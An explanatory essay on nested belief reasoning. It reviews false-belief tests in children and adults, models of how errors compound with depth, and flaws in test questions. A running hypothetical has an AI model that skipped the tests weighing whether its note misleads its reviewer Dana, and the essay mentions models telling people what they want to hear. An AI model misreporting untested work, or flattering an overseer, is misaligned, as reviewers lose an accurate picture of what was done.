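# How errors compound when people and language models reason about what others believe about them

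## What is a belief about a belief, and how are its levels counted?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and other mental states to others. People use it to explain and predict what others do. Beliefs can also be about other beliefs. For example, Ana may think the shop is open, Ben may think that Ana thinks so, and Carol may have a belief about what Ben thinks Ana thinks. Psychologists have studied how people reason about nested beliefs since the early 1980s, at first mainly in children. In the 2020s, researchers began asking large language models much the same questions.

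For language models the matter is partly practical, because a model that forms a picture of what its trainers, testers and readers believe may act on it. How often that picture is wrong is a separate question from how much it affects the model's behaviour. A badly mistaken guess does no harm if it doesn't change what the model does, but even an accurate guess can do a lot of harm if the model uses it to tell people what they want to hear.

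### The false-belief task

Most of the research descends from one short story, which *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) retells. Maxi puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. A child who hears the story must say where Maxi will look when he comes back. The right answer is the cupboard, because Maxi thinks the chocolate is still there. The test works only if Maxi's belief is false. If he had watched his mother move the chocolate, a child with no notion of belief could answer correctly by pointing to where it is.

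Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the task in 1983. It grew out of work on how children understand stories. Perner (2008), in *Oral History Interview*, recalled that Wimmer had become more interested in deception than in physical causes in tales like Hänsel and Gretel. Deceiving someone means giving them a false belief. Their abstract, reproduced on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page, gives the results for two such stories. None of the children aged three to four pointed to the right place in both, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Forgetting explains little of this, since the middle group had forgotten the object's first location in only about a fifth of the cases where they went wrong.

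Wellman and colleagues later pooled 178 studies. Children did worse than chance up to 41 months of age, were right half the time at 44 months, and did better than chance from 48 months. A child who guesses between two places will be right half the time, so the below-chance scores show that the youngest children were reliably naming the place where the chocolate really was, not guessing. Children did equally well whether the experimenter asked where Maxi would look, what he would think or what he would say, and they did no better when the false belief was one they had held themselves a moment earlier.

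Children can answer the question aloud from age four. Some experiments based on infants' reactions suggest that children understand false beliefs much earlier. *Actions do not speak louder than words in an interactive false belief task* (Wenzel, Dörrenberg and colleagues, 2020) describes mixed results from attempts to repeat one of these experiments.

### One belief inside another

In 1985, Perner and Wimmer introduced a story that tests reasoning about what one person thinks another believes. Blackburn, Braüner and Polyanskaya (2015) give a short version in *Second-order false-beliefs, language and logic*. John and Mary see an ice-cream truck in the park and then go separate ways. Each later learns that the truck has moved to the church, but neither knows that the other has heard. The test question is where John thinks Mary will go to buy ice cream.

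The answer is the park. John and Mary are both right about the truck, and the only false belief in the story is John's belief about what Mary believes. According to Blackburn and colleagues, children typically pass between the ages of five and seven. *Children's understanding of second-order mental states* (2009), a review of this research, puts the first successes at about five or six, though results vary somewhat with the method. Psychologists disagree about the reason for the delay. Some think children must first learn a new concept, that a belief can be about another belief, while others think children already have the concept but the longer story requires more memory and language skill.

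In the ice-cream story, a child who says "the church" may be reporting either where the truck is or where Mary thinks it is, and the answer doesn't show which. Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017), in *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, used stories with a third location to separate the two. In their example, Murat leaves his chocolate in a drawer, and his sister Ayla moves it to a toy box. Murat sees her do it through the window, but she does not notice him. Then, while both children are out of the room, their mother moves the chocolate to the TV stand. The child is asked where Ayla thinks Murat will look. The correct answer is "the drawer". A child who says "the toy box" has tracked what Murat believes but not what Ayla thinks he believes, and a child who says "the TV stand" has given the chocolate's actual location.

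Of the answers from 72 children aged five and six, 17% were correct. Among the wrong ones, 65% matched the toy-box answer and 29% the TV-stand answer; in the rest, the child did not reply. Most of these children were therefore taking somebody's belief into account but stopping one level too early. This pattern is not settled. Arslan and colleagues cite one earlier study of somewhat older children in which nobody gave the real location, and preliminary results from another in which 60% of answers did.

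### Counting the levels

The order of a nested belief is the number of times the question refers to a mind, not counting the respondent's outermost "I think", which goes with every answer. "Where is the chocolate?" is zero-order, the Maxi question is first-order and the ice-cream question is second-order. Wanting, knowing and intending count as well as thinking. The same mind can count more than once, so "Ana thinks Ben thinks Ana wants to leave" is third-order although it involves two people. The respondent's own mind also counts when it appears inside someone else's.

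*The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks* reports that research on children leaves the respondent out of the count, whereas most studies of adults count the respondent as the first mind. The same result can therefore appear under two different numbers. That paper describes two well-known studies of adults, from 1998 and 2007, as showing a marked drop in performance after four levels. Street, Siy, Keeling and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, cite the same two studies as evidence that most adults reach at least the fifth order. These claims agree because Street and colleagues count the respondent, so their fifth order is the other paper's fourth level. The Maxi task tests the ability they call second-order, which they say develops at age four or five.

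| Question | Order, leaving the respondent out (used from here on) | Order, counting the respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the chocolate? | 0 | 1 |
| Where does Maxi think it is? | 1 | 2 |
| Where does John think Mary thinks the truck is? | 2 | 3 |
| What does Ana think Ben thinks Carol thinks? | 3 | 4 |
| The same, with a fourth mind added | 4 | 5 |
| The same, with a fifth mind added | 5 | 6 |

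Converting between scales only requires adding or subtracting one, but mistakes still appear in published work. Street and colleagues convert another team's orders 0 to 4 to orders 2 to 5 on their own scale, but adding one to each gives 1 to 5.

Counting the mental verbs in a sentence can also give the wrong level. *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading* analyzes a question from the Imposing Memory Task, a story test used in much of the adult research. In the question, Simon imagines that Betty wants to marry Edward, that Edward really wants to marry Susan, and that Jim would have liked to marry Susan himself. The question has four mental verbs and was meant as a fourth-order item. But none of the three wishes is about another, so the sentence contains three separate second-order beliefs, which a reader can check one at a time. Of the test's 50 questions about mental states, 13 had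 this fault.

### A model and its reviewer

A language model produces text piece by piece, having learned from a very large body of writing which piece is likely to come next. Developers then usually train it further by reward. The model attempts a task, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers and outside testers also give the model artificial tasks to see how it behaves, and these can look much like real use, in which somebody relies on the result. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. People can read that reasoning, but it may not contain everything that shaped the answer. Here, an overseer is any person or system that judges, tests, trains or monitors an AI.

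Suppose Dana, a programmer, asks an AI model to fix a bug in a billing program and reviews the fix before it goes live. The model has changed the code but has not run the tests, and now it has to write her a short note. "The fix works" is a zero-order belief because it concerns only the code. "Dana thinks I tested this" is first-order for the model. "Dana thinks I believe she will not check" is second-order because it involves two minds, Dana's and the model's own as Dana pictures it.

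A model's "beliefs" here are shorthand for the information about Dana that its output depends on. Whether they are anything more than that is an open question. Street and colleagues draw no strong conclusion from high test scores about whether a model has the ability psychologists call theory of mind.

The two beliefs about Dana are also metaperceptions, which are beliefs about how another person sees oneself. The Maxi task involves no metaperception, because the child is outside the story and Maxi has no opinion of the child. Being a metaperception does not add a level to a belief. "Dana thinks I am careless" is first-order, just like "Dana thinks the chocolate is in the drawer". Meta-accuracy is how closely a metaperception matches what the other person actually thinks, and psychologists have measured it in people separately from their performance on story tasks like Maxi's.

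Most practical cases of being observed need only one or two levels. To see that its note might mislead Dana, the model needs to know what she will assume if the note doesn't mention tests. It needs a second level when Dana's actions depend on her guess about the model. For example, she may check because she suspects the model expects her not to. A third level ("Dana thinks I believe she thinks I tested this") would matter only if Dana were planning around what the model thinks she assumes, and a reviewer with twenty other changes waiting is unlikely to do that. If the grader is a program that runs tests, it has no beliefs, and the model only needs to work out what the program checks. Failure at the fifth level is therefore weak evidence about how a person or a model would do under ordinary observation.

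### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose the model can see from the project's records that Dana opened the test results page, and that the page shows no test run for this fix. The model can then work out that Dana knows the fix is untested. If it still writes to her as though she believes the fix was tested, it has lost track of the chain of beliefs despite having every fact it needed.

Now suppose the records do not show what Dana opened. The model assumes that she skipped the results page, as busy reviewers often do, and concludes that she thinks the fix is tested. Its reasoning is valid, but Dana did read the page. The model has a false belief about her because it lacked a fact about what she read.

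Story tests measure the first kind of failure almost exclusively, because the narrator tells the respondent who saw what. The children in Arslan and colleagues' study had every fact they needed but still reasoned about one mind too few. Even a story can mix the two kinds by accident. In one story from the Imposing Memory Task, a prankster named Henry gives his colleague Sam faulty information. Sam suspects a trick and another colleague does not, but readers never learn what Henry intended. Respondents still had to judge whether it was true that Henry wanted to play a trick. *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading* counts seven such unanswerable items among the 50 questions about mental states, and a wrong answer to one of them is not evidence that the respondent lost track of who thought what.

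Outside stories, no narrator states the facts, so missing or mistaken facts are probably a more common problem than losing track of a chain of beliefs. A high score on story questions is little assurance that a model will avoid such errors, because the stories supply information about Dana that the model would otherwise have to find for itself. More careful reasoning can help a model that loses track of the chain, but the model can't work out by reasoning alone whether Dana opened the page.

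## How could errors grow from one level to the next?

A mistake about what Dana believes can grow, stay the same size or cancel out when another mind is added to the chain. Five simple models show how. Most come from work on long calculations or economic games, so they are not evidence about nested beliefs, but they predict different patterns of scores to look for. The numbers below are illustrations unless a study is cited.

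### Independent steps

Suppose a nested question takes one step of reasoning for each mind, and each step succeeds with probability q. If the steps fail independently and the answer is right only when every step is right, accuracy at order k is q^k. A respondent who gets each step right 90% of the time scores 90% at first order, 81% at second and 59% at fifth. Each order's score is 90% of the one before, and any data that fit the model would show a constant ratio like this. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves the q^k formula for any task whose steps fail independently and equally often.

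Small differences in q matter a lot. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to show that the success rate drops below one half after about 7 steps if q is 90% and about 69 if q is 99%. At 99% per step, accuracy at fifth order would be 95%. So if people who almost never miss a first-order question do badly at the fifth order, a constant error rate can't be the reason.

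The steps may also differ in difficulty, so the formula can multiply a separate rate for each. Rates of 95%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% give 29% at fifth order. This version can fit any series of falling scores, because one can choose the rates afterwards. It rules out only a rise, and even a rise can happen by luck. In *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the four language models tested scored 20.0% at fourth order and 21.9% at fifth, perhaps because naming an early location in the story was often enough to get the answer right.

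A respondent who loses track can still guess correctly, which raises the score. If they pick one of n options at random, the expected score is q^k + (1 − q^k)/n, so with four options the 59% becomes 69%. Used in reverse, the formula corrects a score for guessing: a score of 60% on three-option questions means the respondent followed the whole chain only 40% of the time. This correction fails when wrong answers are not random guesses. In Arslan and colleagues' study, which offered three locations, it turns the 17% into a negative number, because most of the wrong answers came from stopping one level early.

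### Errors that cancel

With a yes/no question, two mistakes can cancel out. Suppose the model's note doesn't mention tests, and Dana concludes that nobody ran them. The model misremembers the note as claiming that the tests passed, and also wrongly thinks that Dana distrusts such claims. It correctly concludes that she thinks the fix is untested, but from two false beliefs. If it corrected only its belief about Dana's trust, it would wrongly conclude that she thinks the fix was tested.

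If each step flips the answer with probability e, accuracy at order k is (1 + (1 − 2e)^k)/2. The answer is right whenever the number of flips is even, and each step multiplies the amount by which accuracy exceeds 50% by 1 − 2e. With e at 0.1, accuracy is 66% after five steps. In 59% of cases there are no flips, and in 7% there are two or four flips that cancel out, so about one right answer in nine includes errors. With e at 0.3, accuracy after five steps is barely above 50%, and two right answers in three include errors that cancel out.

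In story tests too, a respondent can give the right answer despite getting the chain of beliefs wrong, for the simpler reason that a shorter chain can have the same answer. A prefix is the first part of a nested belief, as "Ana thinks Ben thinks" is a prefix of "Ana thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks". An analysis by You and colleagues of Hi-ToM, a set of stories for testing language models, found that in 85% of fourth-order questions the correct answer was also the answer to a shorter prefix or the object's real location, so a respondent who stopped early could often be right.

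### Noise and bias

Many beliefs are matters of degree, such as how likely Dana thinks it is that the fix works. Errors about these beliefs add up instead of flipping the answer. Independent noise partly cancels because it is as likely to push an estimate up as down, so its typical size grows with the square root of the number of steps. A constant bias always pushes the same way, so it grows in proportion to the number of steps.

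Suppose each step adds a bias of 1 point and noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. After one step, bias and noise contribute equally to the average squared error. After five, the bias is 5 points, but the noise has a standard deviation of only about 2.2. The typical total error (the square root of the average squared error) is then √(25 + 5), or about 5.5 points, and bias accounts for five-sixths of the average squared error.

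Averaging many attempts removes the noise but not the bias. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction for language models in *Beyond Exponential Decay*. Taking the majority answer from several attempts helps when the attempts make different errors, but not when they all make the same error because the model lacks a fact.

A bias can also shrink from one level to the next. People tend to assume that others know what they themselves know. *The Biases of Others* (Madarász, Danz and Wang, 2018) tested a model in which a person does this to a degree ρ and expects others to do it to the smaller degree ρ². If everyone's ρ is 0.5, each person expects a bias of 0.25 in others, half its real size. The experimental results closely matched this relationship, so people do allow for the bias in others but underestimate it.

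Each step may enlarge or shrink the errors from earlier steps. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, derive a worst-case limit on the final error by compounding these effects. Suppose each of five steps adds the same 1-point bias as before. If each step also halves the error it receives, the total levels off at about 2 points. If each step passes the error on unchanged, the total is 5, and if each step enlarges it by half, the total is about 13. When Li and colleagues trained small language models on problems such as finding the shortest path through a network, errors grew with the number of steps in much the way the limit predicts. The limit was less useful for estimating the size of the errors. It was about 8 times the actual error for one model and at least 100,000 times the actual error for two others.

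Tests usually mark answers as right or wrong, even though errors vary in size. Suppose an answer counts as right if the total error stays within 3.5 points, and the noise follows a bell curve. With bias and noise both at 1 point per step, accuracy falls from 99% at first order to 61% at third and 25% at fifth, with a larger proportional drop at each order. If the noise is only 0.2 points per step, accuracy is still 93% at third order but drops to 11% at fourth, because the accumulated bias has little effect on accuracy until it exceeds the 3.5-point limit.

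Actions have thresholds as well. If Dana runs the tests herself whenever she thinks a bug is at least 20% likely, a model that puts her estimate at 19% when it is 21% will predict the wrong action. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) describes this problem in software agents that plan by tracking one another's beliefs. It proves a limit on how much an agent tracking one level of belief can lose through approximation. It finds no useful limit for deeper nesting, because a slight error about another agent's belief can lead to a badly wrong prediction of what that agent will do.

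### Noise that rises with depth

Deeper levels of reasoning may be inherently harder. Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt assume this in *A Model of Noisy Introspection* (2004), which covers games that people play only once. A player considers what the other will choose, what the other expects the player to choose, and so on. In *Noisy Introspection in the "11–20" Game* (2016), Goeree, Louis and Zhang compare this reasoning to chess, where positions further ahead are harder to picture.

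At each level, the model gives every option a probability proportional to exp(payoff/μ), where μ is the amount of noise. When μ is zero, the best option is certain to be chosen, and when μ is very large, all options are about equally likely. In the version in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013), the noise grows by a constant factor at each level. Suppose there are two options, the better one is always worth 2 points more, and μ starts at 1 and doubles at each level. The probability of the better option then falls with depth, from 88% in the player's own choice to 73%, 62%, 56% and 53% at successive levels of thought about the other player. Because the deepest levels are close to pure guessing, the player's starting belief hardly matters, and the model gives a single prediction for each game.

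Goeree and Holt fitted their model to 37 games, and *Limited Depth of Reasoning and Failure of Cascade Formation in the Laboratory* (Kübler and Weizsäcker, 2004) also estimated that inferences get noisier at higher levels. Goeree, Louis and Zhang use a variant in which noise stays constant for a certain number of levels and choices are random after that, which would produce a sudden drop in accuracy. Players in these models also expect others to make mistakes, and allowing for the chance that Dana will overlook something is not itself an error.

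Limited effort is one plausible reason for the rising noise. In the work on software agents, updating beliefs with 500 samples took 0.15 seconds at one level of nesting and over two minutes at two levels. A reasoner with a fixed amount of time would have to estimate the deeper levels less precisely.

Language models show a similar decline in long calculations. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each and had them keep a running total, usually one word per turn. Accuracy on single turns fell as the task went on, even when the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with correct ones. It fell further when they planted errors in those answers, but earlier mistakes did not affect models that reason before answering. The tasks ran for up to 100 turns, so the finding may not apply to a chain of five beliefs.

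### Shared causes

One false premise can cause errors at every level. A model that wrongly assumes Dana skipped the results page may misjudge both what she thinks about the fix and what she thinks the model believes. If this is the only kind of error and it happens 10% of the time, accuracy is 90% at every level.

Accuracy can therefore exceed q^k. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) treats q^k as a ceiling, arguing that errors which make later errors more likely can only reduce success. But when every step has to be right, the first error already makes the answer wrong, and later errors don't reduce accuracy any further. If five steps each fail 10% of the time and always fail together, all five succeed 90% of the time, compared with 59% if they fail independently.

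A single shared event can also settle every level of a question. You et al. give the example of four people who all see a cake being moved for the last time, and who all know that the others saw it. "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" is a fourth-order question, but that one event is enough to answer it. They define a question's effective order as the number of distinct events needed to settle its successive prefixes, which is one in this example. The average effective order of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions was 2.07. If each event takes one step and each step succeeds 90% of the time, a question with an effective order of two should be answered correctly 81% of the time, compared with 66% if it took four steps.

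| Illustration | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps, 10% error each | 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% | 59% | Steady ratio |
| Yes/no belief, 10% chance of a flip per step | 90% | 82% | 76% | 70% | 66% | Levels off towards 50% |
| Bias 1 and noise 1 per step, tolerance 3.5 | 99% | 86% | 61% | 40% | 25% | Worsening ratio |
| Bias 1 and noise 0.2 per step, tolerance 3.5 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 11% | 0% | Sudden drop |
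| One shared premise, wrong 10% of the time | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | Flat line |

Averages can hide these patterns. If half of a group never errs and the other half gets each step right 60% of the time, the group scores 80%, 68%, 61%, 56% and 54% on five successive levels. The decline slows even though nobody gets better at the deeper levels, because the weaker half soon fails nearly everything while the stronger half keeps the average above 50%.

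The assumption of a steady ratio has already failed one test outside this field. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* explored the idea that an AI agent's risk of failure stays constant throughout a long task, as with radioactive decay. The philosopher Toby Ord, who had advocated the idea, gave it up in February 2026. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* cites an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the risk fell over the course of the task for every model.

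### How much an error matters

Sensitivity is how much behaviour changes when a belief about an observer changes. A mistaken belief changes behaviour by roughly the size of the error times the sensitivity. Suppose Dana thinks there is a 20% chance that the model ran the tests, and the model thinks she puts it at 90%, an error of 70 percentage points. If the model would write in its note to Dana that it skipped the tests, whatever it thinks she believes, its sensitivity is zero and the error has no effect on the note.

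The more confident another model thinks Dana is, the less likely it might be to admit that it skipped the tests. If each extra point of supposed confidence lowers the chance of an admission by half a point, the same error lowers it by 35 points. If each extra point lowers it by four points, an error of only 10 lowers it by 40. Multiplying the error by a fixed rate is only an approximation, and it fails near a threshold, where a tiny error can reverse a decision. It also leaves out the harm that a model can do with an accurate guess.

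Researchers can measure sensitivity in language models by changing what a model believes about its grader. Economists have worked out how sensitivity can vary with depth in nested beliefs. In *Impact of Higher-Order Uncertainty*, Weinstein and Yildiz (2006) consider two firms that each decide how much of a product to make. A firm should make more if demand is high and less if its rival makes a lot, so it has to think about the rival's estimate of demand, the rival's belief about the firm's estimate, and so on. The firm's own estimate gets a weight of 1/2 in the decision, its belief about the rival's estimate gets 1/4, and the weight keeps halving at each further level. An error of 8 units in the firm's own estimate changes its output by 4 units, but the same error at the fourth level, where the weight is 1/16, changes it by half a unit. Errors would have to double at each level to keep the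 same effect, and a constant bias grows much more slowly.

The weights shrink because each firm adjusts its output by only half of any change it expects from its rival. If players adjust by one and a half times the expected change, the weights grow by half at each level, and a mistake about a deeply nested belief can matter more than a mistake about the facts. Weinstein and Yildiz also point to a game that Ariel Rubinstein described in 1989, in which cutting off the chain of "everyone knows that everyone knows" at any finite level can completely change what players do. Dana's review is much less sensitive to deeply nested beliefs. She reads one note and decides whether to run the tests, so the model's first-order belief about her probably matters most.

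## How far can people follow nested beliefs in a story?

Adults have scored from 15% to about 90% on fifth-order questions about stories. The participants were mostly students and online volunteers, so differences between them probably explain little of that range. The questions explain more of it, since readers can answer many of them correctly by following only part of the chain of beliefs. Psychologists disagree about how far this accounts for the high scores.

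### The Imposing Memory Task

In 1998 the psychologists Kinderman, Dunbar and Bentall gave 77 undergraduates the first version of what became the Imposing Memory Task. An experimenter reads out a short story about several people and their dealings with each other, then asks questions with two possible answers. Some questions are about what the characters think or want, at increasing orders of nesting. Others are about facts in the story, to check memory. The factual questions contain about as many details as those about mental states, so someone who has merely forgotten the story should do badly on both.

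According to Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024), in *Does reading words help you to read minds?*, people's accuracy on questions about mental states fell from 85% at fourth order to below 50% at fifth, while their accuracy on memory questions stayed above 90% through the sixth level. Stiller and Dunbar (2007) extended the test to eighth order and found that people's limits clustered around the fourth. Dunbar (2008), in *Mind the Gap; or Why Humans Are Not Just Great Apes*, put the limit at fourth order or lower for about two-thirds of people, and at fifth or lower for three-quarters. These figures are one lower than Dunbar's own, because he also counts the respondent as a level.

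Dunbar argued that an audience watching *Othello* has to grasp that Iago wants Othello to believe that Desdemona loves Cassio and that Cassio loves her back. He placed this at the limit of what most people can follow, and suggested that few people can write good literature because the author has to work one level higher. But neither love is about the other, so on the count used here the plot needs only third-order reasoning, once for each love. Dunbar's example has the same fault as the test question about whom Betty, Edward and Jim wanted to marry.

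The scores seem to measure something that matters socially. In *Perspective-taking and memory capacity predict social network size*, Stiller and Dunbar found that skill at reasoning about mental states better predicted how many people someone had in their innermost circle of friends, while memory better predicted the size of a wider circle. This doesn't settle whether that skill involves following long chains of nested beliefs.

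O'Grady, Kliesch, Smith and Scott-Phillips reviewed the test's questions in *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks* (2015). Besides the broken chains and unanswerable questions described earlier, they found that the memory check was too easy. The typical memory question had no subordinate clauses, while the typical question about mental states had two. In six of the 50 memory questions, the two options differed in a single detail, such as whether somebody was a loan officer or a computer consultant, so a listener could ignore the rest of the sentence. Only one of the 50 questions about mental states had this fault. High memory scores therefore show that people remembered the facts, but not that they could follow equally complex sentences about something other than minds.

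The reported limit could be too low because unanswerable questions reduce scores, or too high because broken chains raise them. *Theory of Mind Development in Adolescence and Early Adulthood* found that difficulty began at lower levels. Its participants did better on the first and second levels of the Imposing Memory Task than on the rest, and in a separate test they understood second-order false beliefs significantly better than third-order ones.

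### Seven levels, acted and narrated

O'Grady and colleagues wrote four new stories. Each contained a chain of seven mental states and, as a control, seven levels of facts unrelated to mental states. In one story, the control is a family tree that ends with Haley's mother's husband's sister's husband's father's wife's son. Actors performed each story in one film, and a storyteller narrated it in another. The questions also came in acted and narrated forms.

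The participants were 66 students at the University of Edinburgh. Stories and questions could each be acted or narrated, and each student saw all four stories, one in each combination. For every question, they watched two clips and picked the one that fitted the story. They could replay the clips as often as they liked, but they couldn't go back to the story.

Participants answered correctly about 90% of the time. Their accuracy didn't detectably decline between first and seventh order, and it was about the same for mental states as for the control facts. O'Grady and colleagues concluded that people can follow at least seven levels. They compared this ability to vision, which is complicated to describe but easy to do.

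O'Grady and colleagues designed the questions to prevent shortcuts. In one fourth-order question, participants choose whether Stephen knows that Elaine is aware that Bernard feels she hardly knows him. The two options differ only in the part about Stephen, so the researchers argued that nobody could choose correctly without understanding the whole sentence.

Jones and colleagues were less sure. Someone who compares the options can see that only Stephen's knowledge is in doubt and can take the rest as true. Longer questions also repeat the answers to shorter ones. To test these concerns, the team gave the stories as text to students in San Diego and analyzed results from 117 of them. Some chose between two options, as in Edinburgh, while others judged whether a single option was true or false.

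The true-or-false group scored 81% and the other group 85%, and the true-or-false group beat chance at every order up to the seventh. Neither group improved reliably over the course of a story's questions, so people probably weren't picking up answers as they went. Unlike in Edinburgh, accuracy on the mental-state questions fell as the order rose, but accuracy on the control questions fell faster. Jones and colleagues also tested GPT-3, an early large language model, which matched the students up to the fourth order but did not reliably beat chance from the fifth to the seventh.

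A score of 81% on true-or-false questions can come from knowing only 62% of the answers and guessing the rest. The wording of the questions also allows a shortcut. In all four stories, the correct written option at fourth, fifth and sixth order is the one with fewer negatives, so a person who always chose that option would get all 12 of these questions right. A similar rule would work for true-or-false judgements. There is no evidence that anybody used such a rule, and the Edinburgh students were at least as accurate on the acted questions, which were scenes rather than sentences.

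### Right answers from shorter chains

In *Is recursive "mindreading" really an exception to limitations on recursive thinking?*, Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023) raised the more general objection that people might be using partial-chain strategies, which means answering a nested question by reasoning through only some of its levels. When a shorter chain gives the same answer as the full one, researchers can't tell from the score which chain a person followed.

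A 2017 version of the Imposing Memory Task includes a ninth-order question. In the story, Frank shares a house with Betty and Brian, who send him out shopping. The question begins with what Frank realized Betty wanted Brian to think, then adds five more mental states before reaching Betty's wish for free-range food. The respondent has to say whether the whole statement is true, and the correct answer is "false".

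The question can be shortened in eight ways by starting from the front and stopping early, and in another eight by starting from the end. Wilson and colleagues worked out the answer to each. Of the 16 shortened versions, 14 are also false. The two exceptions are the shortest from each end: that Frank realized he should buy free-range food, and that Betty wanted him to. Two of the 14 are debatable, since Betty tells Frank what she wants and he becomes confused, but even if both were true, 12 of the 16 would still be false. Someone who followed three of the nine levels would usually answer correctly, and a coin toss would be right half the time.

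Wilson and colleagues found similar problems in more than half of the questions in the 2017 test and in O'Grady and colleagues' study. Many of the other questions had different faults, such as pronouns that could refer to more than one character. Hi-ToM, the test for language models, has the same weakness, according to a later study by You and colleagues.

To prevent these shortcuts, Wilson and colleagues wrote stories in which the characters' beliefs differ much more. In one, Peter leaves a drawing in a box in the garden and goes indoors. His sister Mary hides it behind a bush while Mum, Dad and Gran watch. The wind then blows it under the car without Mary noticing. Mum goes in to answer the door. Dad tells Mary to put the drawing in the kitchen, but while she is on her way, Gran suggests Mum's study instead. Mary then meets Peter, and they leave the drawing pressed in a book in the living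 room. Later, Peter hides it in his bedroom.

The question asks where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks the drawing is. The intended answer is the box, because Peter missed everything that happened in the garden after he left. Most of the shorter chains lead somewhere else:

| Part of the chain that the reader follows | Answer |
|---|---|
| Gran thinks | Study |
| Dad thinks Gran thinks | Kitchen |
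| Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks | Under the car |
| Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks | Behind the bush |
| Peter thinks | Bedroom |
| Peter thinks Mary thinks | Living room |
| Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks | Box |
| The whole chain | Box |

In Study 1, Wilson and colleagues recruited 76 people online and analyzed the results of 66. Each person answered one fifth-order question about each of four stories, first two older ones and then two revised ones. The story stayed on the screen, and each question had seven options, so guessing would be right about 14% of the time. People were right 80% of the time on the older stories and 17% on the revised ones. A $4 bonus for getting everything right made no significant difference to either score.

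The same people answered both sets of questions in the same format, so a weak sample or the use of text can't explain the gap. Tiredness might have contributed, because the revised stories always came second. Study 2 removed that possibility by using only revised stories. It recruited 74 people and analyzed answers from 60. The half who had no special help scored 15%.

The other 30 received several kinds of help at once. They were offered a £10 bonus for a perfect score and encouraged to take their time and use pen and paper. They practised on the story about John, Mary and the ice-cream truck. They then built up to each fifth-order question one person at a time, starting with where Gran thinks the drawing is, then where Dad thinks Gran thinks it is, and so on. They scored 45% on the fifth-order questions.

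That average combines very different results for the two stories. With help, 19 of the 30 people answered the garden question correctly, but only 8 did so for a longer story about trainee chefs, which is not reliably better than guessing. The study can't show whether the money, the encouragement or the step-by-step questions improved the answers. The $4 bonus in Study 1 failed, which suggests that a modest reward is not enough by itself. The people with help also took about 17 minutes on average, compared with under 7 for the others, but they had many more questions to answer.

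| Study | Type of question | Score from guessing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinderman, Dunbar and Bentall | Imposing Memory Task | 50% | Below 50% at fifth order |
| O'Grady and colleagues | Two film clips | 50% | About 90% across all seven orders |
| Jones and colleagues | Text, true or false | 50% | 81% across all seven orders |
| Wilson and colleagues, older stories | Text, seven options | 14% | 80% at fifth order |
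| Wilson and colleagues, revised stories | Text, seven options | 14% | 17% and 15% at fifth order |
| Wilson and colleagues, revised stories with help | Text, seven options | 14% | 45% at fifth order |

The revised questions still allow one shortcut. As the first table shows, a reader who follows only the first three minds in the garden question already gets the right answer, the box, so the question's effective order is three, not five. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that some shorter chains give the right answer. This makes the low scores more striking, because following the first three minds would have been enough.

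The intended answer is also open to challenge. Peter later sees that Mary has the drawing, and he knows the adults were watching the garden, so he could reasonably suppose that they saw her take it out of the box. Some people who answered wrongly in Study 1 may have thought about this more carefully than the question required. For Study 2, Wilson and colleagues edited both stories to give each question one clear answer, but scores without help stayed low.

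### How many combinations of beliefs are there?

Wilson and colleagues give a formula for how quickly the possibilities multiply. Suppose a story has A people, each of whom could hold any one of L beliefs, for example about where a drawing is. At first order there are A·L possibilities. Each further level adds a person, who can be anyone except the person at the level before and can hold any of the L beliefs. This multiplies the total by (A − 1)·L, or A·L − L, so at order R there are A·L·(A·L − L)^(R−1) possibilities.

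With two people and two hiding places, the formula gives 4 possibilities at first order, 8 at second and 4 × 2⁴ = 64 at fifth. The question about Frank's shopping has three people and only two things to believe, which gives 393,216 possibilities at ninth order. Wilson and colleagues write that 262,164 of these are ninth-order combinations, but by their formula all 393,216 are. The garden story has five people and seven places, which gives about 21.5 million possibilities at fifth order.

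A careful reader can find the answer in five steps without going through millions of combinations, because the question names the five people in order and the story gives clues about what each of them saw. The number of combinations is a better guide to how many mistakes are possible than to how much work the reader has to do. Even at second order, the garden story allows 980 combinations, whereas a story with two people and two places allows 8. Wilson and colleagues give this larger number as a likely reason why some adults missed second-order questions about the revised stories, even though many children of five or six can answer simpler ones.

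Preventing shortcuts adds to the problem, because a story in which every shorter chain of beliefs has its own answer needs more places and more events that only some of the characters see. A low score may then come partly from losing track of who was where, and only partly from the nesting.

### Effort before errors

People may find deeper nesting harder to follow well before they start giving wrong answers. Whalen, Zunshine and Holquist (2012), in *Theory of Mind and embedding of perspective*, timed 16 adults as they read 84 passages of equal, short length. Each passage had one or three characters and zero to five levels of nested perspective. "I went to the store" has no levels, and "I remembered I went to the store" has one. Readers pressed a key to reveal each group of words and couldn't go back.

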